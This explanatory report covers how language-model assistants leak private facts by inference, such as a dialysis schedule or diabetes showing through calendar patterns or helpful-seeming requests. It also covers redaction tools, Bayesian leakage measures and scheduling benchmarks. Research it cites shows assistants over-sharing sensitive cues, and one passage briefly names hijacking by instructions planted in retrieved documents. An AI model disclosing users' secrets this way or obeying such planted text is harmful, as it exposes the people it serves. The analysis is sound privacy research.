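# Why privacy prompts and redaction do not stop people inferring secrets from what language models write

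## Stating a secret and letting it be inferred

Inferential leakage happens when text reveals a private fact without stating it. People have always given secrets away indirectly. A colleague who starts wearing a suit and leaving early on Thursdays, for example, may be interviewing for another job. This is now a practical problem for AI because assistants read a person's mail and calendar and write to others on that person's behalf. Even if an assistant leaves out every sensitive word, a reader may still work out the secret from what remains.

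Two common defences are to tell the model to be discreet and to run software that removes sensitive words. Both work better against open disclosure than against inference. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on routine errands such as booking a hotel. When told to protect privacy, three of the five almost never named the user's illness, religion or money trouble, but a second model that read only the exchange could still guess it in a sizeable minority of cases.

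### How an assistant handles private information

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Everything it works from at a given moment is in its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* describes this as a "working memory", separate from the training data. The window holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the software has loaded. If the reason for someone's absence is in the window, it can affect any word of the reply, whether or not the reply mentions it.

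Private facts reach the model's context window by several routes. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The user doesn't have to ask it to remember anything. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that condenses many conversations into a running summary of the user. A remark the user made in March about a clinic can therefore be in the context window when the assistant answers a colleague in October.

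Many assistants also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a calendar, a search engine or a booking service. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result returns to the conversation. The request itself can contain private information. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT searches the web, it may include remembered details in the query, such as the user's location or diet. Whoever operates the search then receives those details too.

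A secret can therefore leak through many channels. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of the field, lists six: the queries an agent constructs, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, what it writes to memory, and its final answer. A filter on the final answer covers only one of these. In this report, an observer is anyone who receives some of this output and may draw conclusions from it.

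| Observer | What reaches them |
|---|---|
| The recipient of a message, and anyone copied in | The finished reply |
| Another agent, such as one that collects everybody's free times | Messages between agents, which may hold far more than the final result |
| The outside service behind a tool | The request, with its search terms or form fields |
| The company that runs the model, or someone who intercepts the traffic | The whole prompt |
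| A reader of logs, such as an engineer, an auditor or an intruder | Stored copies of any of the above |
| A later user or session with access to the same memory | Whatever the agent wrote there |

A stored copy can remain after the original is deleted. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

None of these observers has to be hostile. Huang and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" recipient. In security research, the term means someone who asks no trick questions but draws whatever conclusions general knowledge allows, which describes most people who receive email.

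### One meeting, three replies

Suppose Maria has dialysis on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, and a colleague writes to her assistant asking for a time next week to go over a budget. The reason for her absences is the protected fact, the piece of private information that should not reach a given observer. The observer here is the colleague. The same fact need not be kept from her doctor, or perhaps from her manager.

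The assistant might reply that Maria is at dialysis on Monday but could do Tuesday at ten. This is direct disclosure because the output states the protected fact. Replacing "dialysis" with a synonym such as "renal treatment" would still be direct disclosure.

Or it might reply that Maria is out every Monday, Wednesday and Friday until one and is usually worn out afterwards, so Tuesday at ten would be best. This reply contains no medical words, but the three regular half-days and the exhaustion are cues, details that make the protected fact more or less likely without stating it. A colleague whose father was on dialysis may recognise the timetable. Inferential leakage is the change such cues cause in an observer's belief about the protected fact, without direct disclosure.

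Or it might reply that Tuesday at ten works. The colleague has what he asked for and has learned very little else.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, use nearly the same case to introduce their work on agents that exchange messages. A coordinator needs only one feasible time, but a conventional workflow may send it the whole pattern of availability or a summary of the reasons behind it. They argue that deleting "medical" or "legal" from that message may not be enough, because the pattern can still point to the reason. How strongly it does so can be calculated.

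When an assistant writes the long reply where the short one would do, it is often trying to help. In the leading example from Huang and colleagues, an assistant books a work trip for a user with diabetes and asks the travel coordinator for an in-room refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The user's stated constraints called for neither. The model derived both requests from medical records in its memory, and a coordinator with ordinary knowledge can infer the diabetes from them.

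Users who read a draft before it goes out may not catch the secrets it reveals. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) cites an agent that answered a manager's email and mentioned that the user was talking to other companies about a new job, which it had learned from the calendar. In the paper's survey, 300 people each wrote a reply to a message and then compared it with an agent's reply that contained sensitive details. Of these, 48.0% preferred the agent's reply or thought both equally good. The rate of harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% counting only those who preferred the agent's reply, and to 55.0% including those who liked both. The agent's replies stated the sensitive details openly. A cue that only lets readers infer a secret is presumably harder to notice, especially for the user, who already knows the secret and has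 no need to infer it.

### When an inference breaches privacy

It is not obvious that the long reply wrongs Maria, since everything in it is true and the colleague did nothing except think. Much of the research on assistants and privacy approaches such cases with a theory called contextual integrity. Nissenbaum proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) in response to public surveillance, which older theories of privacy handled badly. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it belongs to.

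Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, says such a norm has to specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it moves. She calls those terms the transmission principle, such as "with consent" or "in confidence". If any of the five changes, an acceptable flow can become a breach. Maria's diagnosis may pass from her to her doctor in confidence, but not from her assistant to a colleague who wants to discuss a budget. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on the data that agents hand to outside tools, gives the more everyday example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a request for product support, even if the agent has legitimate access to it in both cases.

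Nissenbaum's 2019 article is mostly about facts that somebody derives, rather than the facts somebody sends that have been discussed so far. For example, the American retailer Target analysed purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Nissenbaum rejects the usual defence that the shop held the records legitimately and so was free to conclude whatever it could from them. She argues that norms attach to types of information, and pregnancy is a different type from toiletries. Similarly, heart disease is still subject to medical confidentiality, even though it may be derivable from body weight and lifestyle. If anything, she suggests, the restrictions on information about pregnancy should extend to the purchases of vitamins and toiletries that reveal it.

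The argument is stronger against an assistant than against a shop. The shop's defenders can appeal to a right to think and to reason from data one owns. Maria's colleague has the same right, and it would be odd to blame him for recognising a timetable. This defence doesn't cover the assistant, because it wrote the message and could have written a less revealing one.

Huang and colleagues use a stricter standard and count any inference of a sensitive attribute as a violation, reasoning that a recipient cannot unlearn it. They apply this standard only to tasks that an assistant can complete without acting on the sensitive records. Without this restriction, it would also count proper disclosures as violations. For example, an airline that has to bring a wheelchair to the gate learns something about the passenger's health, and that flow is proper on Nissenbaum's account.

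A little evidence suggests that users think along these lines. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that a request for help with a sick-leave email is enough for a model to infer the writer's role at work, their relationship with the manager and something about their health. The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from the users' own chat histories. The participants were more curious than distressed, but they were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and third-party apps using the inferences than with the company that runs the chatbot doing so. The sample is small, but the result is what contextual integrity would predict, since the facts stayed the same and only the recipient and the use changed.

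Two better-known threats are separate problems. One is memorisation, where a model repeats passages from its training data and can reveal the secrets of people whose text was in it. Lahjouji and Colaco recount that this was the main privacy worry when chatbots only answered questions. The other is hijacking, where an attacker plants instructions in a document that an agent will retrieve, and the agent follows them and may send private data out. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) mentions this weakness in its review of earlier work. Maria's case involves neither, because her diagnosis was in the context window for a legitimate reason and her colleague asked an honest question.

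### The two defences

A privacy prompt is an instruction to a model not to reveal sensitive or unnecessary information. It is usually part of the system prompt, and it shares the context window with the facts it is meant to protect. Those facts stay there, and the model must decide for itself in each new situation which details are sensitive and which the recipient needs.

Redaction means finding sensitive stretches of text and deleting them or replacing them with placeholders, usually with separate software. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) describes redacting a query before it reaches the model. A tool on the user's own device or an employer's servers rewrites the query, the model works on the sanitised version, and the tool may then restore the missing details in the answer. Such tools often look for particular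 words and patterns, or use named-entity recognition, which labels the names of people, places and organisations. This keeps the redacted details from the company that runs the model. Redaction can also be applied to the model's output, before a message is sent. That keeps details from the recipient, but by then the company has already received everything.

### Measuring leakage as a change in belief

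Almost any message shifts its reader's beliefs a little, and a rule against all such shifts would forbid writing altogether. What one needs is the size of the shift. Leakage is the move from what an observer believed before reading the message (the prior) to what the observer believes afterwards (the posterior), and Bayes' rule links the two. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 5 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

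posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(message, if the protected fact is true) ÷ P(message, if it is false)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a message would appear if the fact were true than if it were false. In the travel coordinator example, suppose, with invented figures, that 2 travellers in 100 have diabetes that requires insulin, so the prior odds are 2 to 98. Suppose also that 30% of those travellers ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies, and 0.5% of everyone else does. The likelihood ratio is then 60 and the posterior odds are 120 to 98, so one request raises the coordinator's belief from 2% to about 55%.

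A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the message is equally likely whether or not the secret is true, so the odds don't change and nothing has leaked. A request for a non-smoking room probably has a ratio close to 1. A ratio below 1 also changes the observer's belief, by lowering it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator, without mentioning medicine, and they regard this as meeting the user's need without revealing the condition. The question would still raise the coordinator's belief that the user takes insulin, but by much less. If 40% of insulin users and 10% of other travellers would ask it, the ratio is 4 and the coordinator's probability rises to between 7% and 8%.

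Experimenters cannot measure an observer's beliefs directly, so they mostly count correct guesses. Huang and colleagues give a second model the incoming request and the reply, and record how often its top guesses include the sensitive attribute. They then subtract the rate at which it guesses the same attribute from replies written without the sensitive records, which serves as the prior. Their formula does not exclude replies that also state the attribute outright, so the inferential rate measures inference from cues alone only where direct disclosure is close to zero. Xu and colleagues instead compare an attacker who reads the internal messages, tool requests, logs and memory with a baseline attacker who has only the public result, so they do not count what the result itself reveals.

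Measures that count guesses can all miss a leak, because an observer's belief can change substantially without changing the guess. A coordinator whose suspicion of diabetes has risen from 2% to 8% may well still name something else, and the count will then show no leak.

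## How a pattern of free and busy hours reveals its cause

Many office calendars can hide the titles of appointments and show colleagues only which hours are busy. The busy hours and the way they repeat form a residual pattern, the structure left after the sensitive words are removed. Bayes' rule shows how strongly such a pattern can point to its cause.

### A worked example

Suppose a calendar marks every Monday, Wednesday and Friday from 13:00 to 17:00 as "busy" and gives no other details about those hours. A colleague considers three explanations, with these illustrative probabilities before looking at the calendar: dialysis (0.2%), a course or second job (5%), and anything else (94.8%).

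The colleague also needs to know how often each explanation would produce exactly these hours. Suppose the pattern occurs in one in 10 dialysis patients, one in 500 people with a course or second job, and one in 50,000 of everyone else.

| Explanation | People per million | Chance of this exact pattern | People who show it | Share of those who show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | 2,000 | 0.10 | 200 | 63% |
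| Course or second job | 50,000 | 0.002 | 100 | 31% |
| Anything else | 948,000 | 0.00002 | 19 | 6% |

About 319 people in the million have this calendar, and 200 of them are on dialysis, so the probability the colleague assigns to dialysis rises from 0.2% to about 63%. The likelihood ratio is roughly 840, compared with 60 for the invented request for a medical refrigerator.

Suppose the entries originally read "dialysis" and software replaced the word with "busy". The numbers in the table would stay the same, because each one describes either how common an explanation is or how often it produces these hours, and neither depends on the entry's title. The replacement does give some protection, because a colleague who read the title would be certain of dialysis, while one who saw only the hours could be only 63% sure. But deleting more words cannot lower that probability, because the calendar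 has no other words about those hours.

The assumption that one patient in ten has this exact pattern is based on how clinics schedule treatment. According to NIDDK's *Hemodialysis*, a guide from the US government's kidney institute, patients at a dialysis centre usually have a fixed slot three times a week, either Monday, Wednesday and Friday or Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, and each session lasts about four hours. Northwest Kidney Centers' *Dialysis in a Center* lists three daily shifts: early morning, midday and evening. Patients come at the same time on each treatment day, according to Washington University in St. Louis. Two sets of days and three shifts make six main timetables, so if patients were spread evenly, about one in six would have each one. Some patients have treatment at home and exact hours vary between centres, so a lower figure of one in ten is a reasonable guess.

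The prior of 0.2% is close to the rate in the whole American population. The American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure United States* (2026) reports that 557,869 Americans are on dialysis, or roughly one person in 600. It also reports that more than 80% of people on dialysis cannot work, so the prior for somebody with an office job should be lower. With a prior of 0.05%, the posterior falls to about 30%. If instead "anything else" produced these hours ten times as often as assumed, perhaps because childcare often falls on three afternoons, the posterior would be about 41%. The 63% is therefore only a rough estimate, but under any of these assumptions the calendar makes a remote possibility likely enough for a colleague to take seriously.

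### What makes a pattern telling

Many regular patterns reveal almost nothing. A calendar that is busy from 12:00 to 13:00 every weekday is as regular as the dialysis timetable, but people block out their lunch hour regardless of their health. If 30% of dialysis patients do this and 30% of everyone else does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the colleague's belief stays at 0.2%.

A pattern points to a cause when it is common under one explanation and rare under the others. A week with meetings at 9:20 on Monday, 14:15 on Tuesday and 11:40 on Thursday may be unlike any other week in the company, but no particular cause predicts those times, so their rarity alone isn't evidence for any of them. Regularity matters because institutions such as clinics, courts and universities run on fixed timetables, while most ordinary errands do not.

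The observer also has to know the dialysis timetable. A colleague who has never heard how dialysis works would expect these hours from a patient no more often than from anybody else, which is one time in 50,000. From the same calendar, this colleague would put the probability of a course or second job at about 84% and the probability of dialysis at 0.03%, which is lower than before seeing the calendar. A colleague who knows the timetable, and also knows that the person has no second job and is not studying, would put the probability of dialysis at about 91%. The assistant that shares the calendar usually doesn't know which of these colleagues is looking at it.

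A court case can also show up in a calendar. According to the British government's guide *How jury service works*, jurors in England and Wales usually have to be at court from 10:00 to 17:30, Monday to Friday, for up to ten working days. A calendar that is busy for exactly those hours on ten consecutive weekdays, but not in other weeks, would suggest a court to anyone who had served on a jury. A holiday would normally block out whole days, and a training course would probably start earlier. Jury service is harmless and fairly common, but a defendant or a party to a lawsuit might keep similar hours, so a colleague may wonder why the person is at court. A single afternoon at the same court would be hard to distinguish from a dental appointment or a school play.

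All of this assumes the colleague sees the whole pattern. An assistant that replies with a single free slot reveals very little of it. Several assistants trying to agree on a time often send one another much more, and researchers were measuring this loss of privacy long before language models.

### The origin of the measure

In the early 2000s, several research groups were building software assistants that scheduled meetings for office workers. One popular method was distributed constraint optimisation, in which each assistant keeps its own user's preferences and exchanges messages with the others until they find the timetable that suits the group best. Privacy was a main argument for the method, since no central computer has to hold everybody's calendar. Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) tested that argument in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*.

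Their framework treats a person's private information as one of a set of states. In their example, three people want to meet at either 9:00 or 16:00. Each person is available or unavailable at each time, so each has four possible states. An observer who knows nothing gives each state a probability of one quarter. If a message shows that a person cannot make 9:00, two of that person's states drop out and the other two rise to one half each. The framework assigns a value to the observer's beliefs, and the privacy loss is the value before the negotiation minus the value after it.

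Privacy loss can be measured in several ways, and the results differ greatly. Suppose an observer starts with 10,000 possible timetables and the messages rule out all but 20. One of the six measures that Maheswaran and colleagues tried is the chance that the observer guesses the timetable wrongly. By that measure the person has lost only 5% of their privacy, since 19 guesses in 20 would still be wrong. By the share of possible timetables eliminated, the loss is 99.8%. By entropy, which counts the bits of uncertainty that remain, it is about 67%. Maheswaran and colleagues regarded the guessing measure as the easiest of the six to dismiss. It can show little loss even when the observer has ruled out nearly every timetable, and the counts of correct guesses in current experiments on language models have the same weakness.

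The results did not favour the distributed methods. In a test with three agents and two meetings, centralised scheduling lost a third of the available privacy, because two agents revealed everything to the third and nothing to each other. One distributed method lost at least two thirds, and another did worse than centralised scheduling on five of the six measures. In the longer journal version, *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning*, Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2006) concluded that spreading the work among agents does not protect privacy by itself. The agents must also lack some background knowledge about how the problem fits together, such as who has to meet whom.

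Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues repeated the test with newer methods in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (2005). Their agents inferred private preferences by arithmetic. For example, if everyone knows that a meeting is worth 5 points to a participant, and a message shows that the participant would gain a net 3 points from holding it at ten o'clock, then keeping ten o'clock free must be worth 2 points to them. When a message gives only a total for several people, the recipient can still rule out every combination that does not add up to it. The two best methods, Adopt and DPOP, lost less than half as much privacy as centralised scheduling, as measured by entropy.

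That advantage depended on how hard the observer worked. Greenstadt and colleagues tried a more thorough attack on DPOP, running the method on every possible set of preferences and keeping only the sets that would have produced the messages an agent had received. This took days, compared with hours for the simpler inference, and it raised DPOP's loss to about the level of centralised scheduling or above it. Programming details could also affect privacy. Adopt protects people partly because a recipient cannot tell whose preferences went into a total, but one way of programming it adds a large fixed number for each preference, which lets a recipient count the preferences by rounding. In one scenario, the loss rose from 0.18 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, when recipients knew who had contributed to each total.

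The agents also lost privacy unevenly. They passed messages along a chain, and the agent at the top lost none in any scenario, while the one at the bottom lost the most. *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe, 2006) presents the work as a study of the trade-off between privacy and efficiency, since design choices that make scheduling faster can also reveal more.

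### Language models that negotiate meetings

CalBench (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Five agents, each with a private 16-slot calendar, arrange a series of three-participant meetings by writing to one another in ordinary English. Some slots are free, and others contain errands or earlier meetings, which an agent can sometimes move at a cost. The entries have private labels, such as "Intake session at the Willow Tree Eating Disorder Clinic". The system prompt forbids agents to share the details of an entry with anyone who isn't part of it, or to reveal their costs in figures, but they may say in general terms that a slot would be difficult.

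CalBench keeps the name Valuations of Possible States for its measure of leakage. An observer starts out completely uncertain, with a belief of 0.5 that any given slot in another agent's calendar is occupied. The measure adds up how far the observer's beliefs move from 0.5 across all the slots.

The test software relies on the agents' own reports of how their beliefs change, because no fixed rule can work this out from a sentence of English. After each round, every agent rates from −3 to 3 how its belief about each slot in each other agent's calendar has changed. Only changes towards the truth count. A change of 3 counts as one slot-equivalent, and smaller changes count in proportion. The researchers then subtract a fixed allowance of five slots per agent per game, because no one can schedule a meeting without revealing something.

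The researchers observed no leak of a private label in the main games, but the agents revealed a good deal about their hours. Leakage above the allowance ranged from about 3.5 to 19 slot-equivalents per game, depending on the model and the setting. This total covers several observers and rounds, so it can exceed the 16 slots in one calendar. In the games where moving some entries carried a higher penalty than moving others, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest figure, 3.49, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 15.27.

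The agents occasionally revealed labels. In an earlier set of 504 games, some with one agent instructed to probe the others, a keyword search found 35 messages that revealed a label out of 36,858, or about one in a thousand. The same search found almost 7,000 messages that appeared to pass on a third agent's availability. An observer can therefore learn about someone's hours without exchanging a message with that person's assistant.

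Conventional scheduling programs provide a useful comparison, because the four that the CalBench researchers ran cannot leak a label at all. Their messages contain only slot numbers, costs, scores and simple replies. Two of them still revealed a lot:

| Program | What it sends | Meetings scheduled | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot | 100% | 12.40 |
| DSM-welfare | Scores for many proposed slots | 100% | 25.05 |
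| SD-MAP | Yes-or-no answers, one slot at a time | 62.2% | 0.12 |
| DSM-private | Scores for at most two slots at a time | 45.8% | 0.00 |

These figures come from games in which moving any entry carried the same penalty. The researchers calculated the leakage from fixed rules for each type of message, so their results aren't directly comparable with those for language models. Within the table, though, the programs that revealed almost nothing also failed to arrange many of the meetings.

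### What the leakage figures cover

CalBench measures what agents infer about which hours are occupied, and the older studies measured what agents inferred about how much each person valued an hour. Neither measures inference about why the hours are occupied. In the dialysis example, an observer first learns which hours are occupied and then infers the cause from them. CalBench covers only the first of these steps.

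The second step could hardly succeed in CalBench. The software assigns errands to random slots and takes their labels from a separate list, so apparently nothing about the hours of a clinic visit distinguishes it from a trip to the library. Real clinic visits, by contrast, follow the clinic's timetable. A low score also doesn't guarantee that a real secret is safe, because the right three afternoons may be enough to suggest dialysis, while an observer could see every lunch hour in a person's calendar and learn nothing about their health.

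The figures also depend on the agents' reports of their own beliefs, which are noisy. Only about 53% of the reported belief changes went in the right direction. The measure counts correct changes but not wrong ones, so an agent that changed its beliefs at random would still appear to have learned something, which could inflate the scores.

The numbers may also be too low. The CalBench researchers gave the messages from 90 games to another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked it what each recipient should have concluded. It found about 4,490 slot-equivalents of correct inference, against about 1,752 in the agents' own reports, before the allowance. Its conclusions were also right slightly more often, at 59%. When the outside model and the agents both reported a change in belief about a slot, they agreed on its direction 64% of the time. An agent busy negotiating may miss inferences that a model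 only reading the messages would make, much as Greenstadt and colleagues' quick inference missed what their exhaustive one found. The comparisons between models are probably more useful than the exact numbers, but they also need some caution.

The agent that spoke first in a negotiation clearly leaked more than those that spoke later, at 4.71 slot-equivalents per meeting against 3.78. The first speaker has to propose times or rule them out before it has seen what the others will reveal. Speaking first brought no measurable advantage, since the first speaker's costs were about the same as everyone else's.

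### Withholding costs and sharing burdens

An agent that says less about its calendar may make it harder for the group to choose a fair time. If nobody knows that moving an errand would be very disruptive for one person, the others may well ask that person to move it. CalBench measures fairness by calculating how much each agent's burden exceeds what it would be under the best possible schedule, then comparing that excess with the average for its game. Larger differences mean the burden is shared less evenly.

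GPT-5.4 Mini fits this account. In the games with varied costs, its leakage was fairly low at 4.60 slot-equivalents, but it had the worst fairness score, 1.376, and the highest extra cost. It proposed its own slots about as often as the other models and reported its availability at least as often, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the others. The researchers suggest that its leakage was low partly because it left out information its teammates needed to divide the burden fairly. This is plausible, because saying that slot 4 would be hard to move also reveals that slot 4 is occupied.

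Llama 4 Maverick shows that privacy and fairness don't have to conflict, at least in this setting. In the same games, it had the lowest leakage of all the models, the best fairness score (0.627), the lowest extra cost, and the fewest messages per meeting scheduled. The evidence that privacy and fairness sometimes conflict comes largely from GPT-5.4 Mini, which may just be a poorer negotiator. Still, an instruction to keep all costs private covers both "that slot would be difficult for me" and the name of a clinic, although only the first helps the group choose a time.

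## What redaction guarantees and what it leaves behind

A calendar that shows "busy" in place of "dialysis" is a simple case of redaction, because the title has its own field. In an email or a prompt, a sensitive detail can be anywhere, so a redaction tool has to find it before removing it.

### How a redaction tool works

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs on the user's computer and edits each prompt before it goes to the company that runs the model. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot to polish this sentence: "Maria Ortiz (maria.ortiz@example.com, EMP-20417) has dialysis at Northgate Hospital every Monday, Wednesday and Friday." The tool would process it in four steps.

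1. Pattern rules search for text with a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and passwords for software. They find the email address, and the employee number if somebody has written a rule for its format.
2. Named-entity recognition looks for names that have no fixed format. It should find "Maria Ortiz" and "Northgate Hospital".
3. The tool replaces each item with a typed placeholder, such as PERSON_1 or EMAIL_1. A repeated name gets the same placeholder each time, so the model can tell that two sentences are about one person. The tool keeps the list of originals in memory and never saves it to disk.
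4. When the answer comes back, the tool searches it for the placeholders and restores the originals.

The company receives "PERSON_1 (EMAIL_1, EMPLOYEE_ID_1) has dialysis at ORG_1 every Monday, Wednesday and Friday." The tool leaves the word "dialysis" in place because it is neither a name nor an identifier. Maria's employer could add medical terms to the tool's list, but the three days would remain, and a placeholder such as CONDITION_1 would show that a condition had been hidden. The company may also know who wrote the prompt. As Agyemang and colleagues point out, removing an employer's name from a prompt doesn't hide it from a provider that has the name in its billing records.

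They describe the tool's privacy guarantee as "exactly the detector's recall", meaning the share of listed items that the detector finds. If it finds 95% of email addresses, the other 5% go out unchanged. They measured this on 500 artificial documents containing 1,946 labelled identifiers:

| Type of text | Share left in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Email addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers | 0% |
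| Employee numbers | 0% with a rule for their format, 79.8% without |
| Postal addresses | 6.0% |
| Names of people | 12.3% |
| Names of organisations | 25.9% |

Pattern rules alone left 60% of the identifiers in place, and adding named-entity recognition cut this to 7%. The researchers eliminated the rest only when they also had a small model on the user's computer answer 94% of the prompts, so those prompts were never sent elsewhere. Real prompts vary more than these templates and would probably expose more gaps.

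### The argument for redaction

Redaction fully protects a secret if three things are true:

1. The sensitive content consists of stretches of text that somebody can list in advance, by type or by example.
2. The detector finds those stretches.
3. What remains is independent of the protected fact, so that an observer would be equally likely to see it whether the fact was true or false.

Recall measures the share of listed items that the detector finds, but not whether the list is complete or what an observer can infer from the remaining text.

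Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, doubted that anybody could write such a list. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks about custody of her children and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's message to Charlie. Deleting every message that contains the word "divorce" would leave the question about custody, which reveals much the same thing. A pattern rule can miss even a social security number if the writer spells out the digits. Brown and colleagues were writing about training data, but an assistant's messages raise the same problem.

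In 2022, some researchers thought software could not yet link custody to divorce. Current language models do this easily. This makes better detectors possible, but it also helps any observer with access to such a model.

*Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) compares Presidio, Microsoft's widely used redaction tool, with a "privacy gateway", a language model that follows written rules based on European data protection law. The gateway assesses what a competent stranger with internet access could work out from a prompt, then replaces or generalises the telling details. On 127 test prompts, Presidio removed 52.6% of explicit personal identifiers and the gateway removed all of them. Presidio removed 3.1% of trade secrets that were recognisable only from context, while the gateway removed 89.9%.

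The gateway took 14 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio. The smaller models the researchers ran on an ordinary PC couldn't do the job, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to stand in for a future local model. Anyone who used Gemini this way in practice would be sending the unredacted prompt to another outside company.

### When neighbouring entries give a value away

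Even a perfect detector cannot make the remaining text independent of the protected fact. Suppose a log records whether a patient with a long illness spent each night at home or in hospital. Both are equally common overall, and each night has a 90% chance of being the same as the night before. At the patient's request, the software deletes the first night in the log.

An observer who sees the second night can guess that the patient was in the same place on the first, and will be right 90% of the time. If the software deletes the second night too, the observer can use the third. The patient was in the same place on the first and third nights if their location stayed the same twice (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or changed twice (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the guess is right 82% of the time. In general, if the nearest visible night is k nights away, the accuracy is (1 + 0.8^k) ÷ 2.

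| Distance to the nearest visible night | Accuracy of the best guess | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.00 |
| 2 | 82% | 4.56 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 3.10 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 2.39 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 1.97 |

An observer without the log would be right half the time. Deleting the entry helps, since the observer is no longer certain, but most of the information is still in the log.

If the deleted night is in the middle of the log, the observer can see the nights before and after it. These agree 82% of the time, and the observer's guess is then right in 98.8% of cases. When they disagree, the guess is right only half the time. Average accuracy is therefore still 90%, the same as when the observer sees only one neighbouring night. But for most patients, seeing both nights makes the observer almost certain instead of fairly confident, and a count of correct guesses would not show this.

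### Hiding the neighbours at random

European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, often called the right to be forgotten. Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026), in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, argue that erasing the requested entry is not enough if the remaining data still reveal it. They define leakage using the likelihood ratio:

leakage = log of the largest possible value of P(output | entry was x) ÷ P(output | entry was x′)

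Here x and x′ are two possible values of the erased entry, and the output is everything the software releases. Capping this quantity limits how far any output can shift an observer's odds, whatever the observer believed beforehand.

If the cap allows the odds to double at most, the nearest visible night in the hospital log must be at least five nights from the hidden one, so hiding the first night means deleting the next four as well. For a night in the middle of the log, the likelihood ratios from the two sides multiply, so the software has to delete seven nights on each side, or 15 nights including the hidden one.

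Random deletion can reduce this loss when one value reveals more than the other. Massny and colleagues use an example with a rare state that follows the ordinary state 1% of the time and itself 20% of the time. If the rare state is a night in hospital and the ordinary state is a night at home, seeing the patient in hospital on the second night multiplies the odds that they were there on the first night by 20. Seeing them at home on the second night multiplies the odds that they were at home on the first by only 1.24.

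If the software hid only the hospital nights, every blank would mean "hospital", so it has to blank out some of the nights at home too. For a log with just one neighbouring night and the same cap, under the researchers' formula, the software hides that night whenever it was spent in hospital and about 15% of the time when it was spent at home. A blank can then at most double the observer's odds. The software still releases the neighbouring night about 84% of the time, while a rule that ignored where the night was spent would have to delete it every time.

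In a longer log, the software makes a similar choice for each night. Hiding more now lets it show more later, and once it has saved enough of its allowance, it can release everything that follows. Massny and colleagues worked out the best sequence of choices for any rule that treats each entry separately. In the first hospital log, where both values are equally revealing, the best such rule deletes the next four nights, and random hiding does no better.

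Unlike ordinary redaction, this method limits what an observer can infer from the remaining data, but it also erases entries that nobody asked to erase. It requires knowing how strongly the entries are correlated, which nobody knows for the sentences in an email. So far it works only for entries with two possible values.

### Estimating the correlations in ordinary text

Researchers have tried to use the web as a substitute for that table. *Web-Based Inference Detection* (Staddon, Golle and Zimny, 2007) proposed a check for documents awaiting release. The software picks out a document's main keywords, searches the web for combinations of them, and looks for new terms in the pages it finds. A person then reviews any worrying connections. A related talk, also titled *Web-based Inference Detection* (Chow, Golle and Staddon, 2007), illustrated the idea with a declassified FBI report. Most web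 pages that contained the words "sibling", "Saudi" and "magnate" also contained "Osama bin Laden".

Sánchez and Batet later turned this approach into a formal standard called C-sanitized. A document meets it if no remaining term or group of terms unambiguously discloses any concept on a list of protected ones to a reader with general knowledge. They estimate disclosure from how often terms appear together on the web, using pointwise mutual information. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the concept's posterior probability to its prior, so it measures the same change in belief as Bayes' rule.

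In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) consider mutual-information methods hard to apply in practice because people can express the same content in so many ways. The web is also a poor guide to what a particular observer knows. A search might connect three fixed half-days a week with dialysis, but it couldn't reveal that Maria's colleague had a father on dialysis.

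### Whose record it is

An observer may try to work out whose record a redacted text is (re-identification) or something about the person, such as an illness (attribute inference). Removing names makes re-identification harder, but it does nothing to stop attribute inference by an observer who already knows who the person is, as Maria's colleague does when he looks at her calendar.

Grötzner and Tippe state explicitly that their gateway may leave a medical condition in a prompt as long as it estimates that at least five people could fit the description. Its perfect score on explicit personal identifiers is therefore reassuring for someone who wants to stay anonymous to an AI company, but it is little evidence of protection from a colleague.

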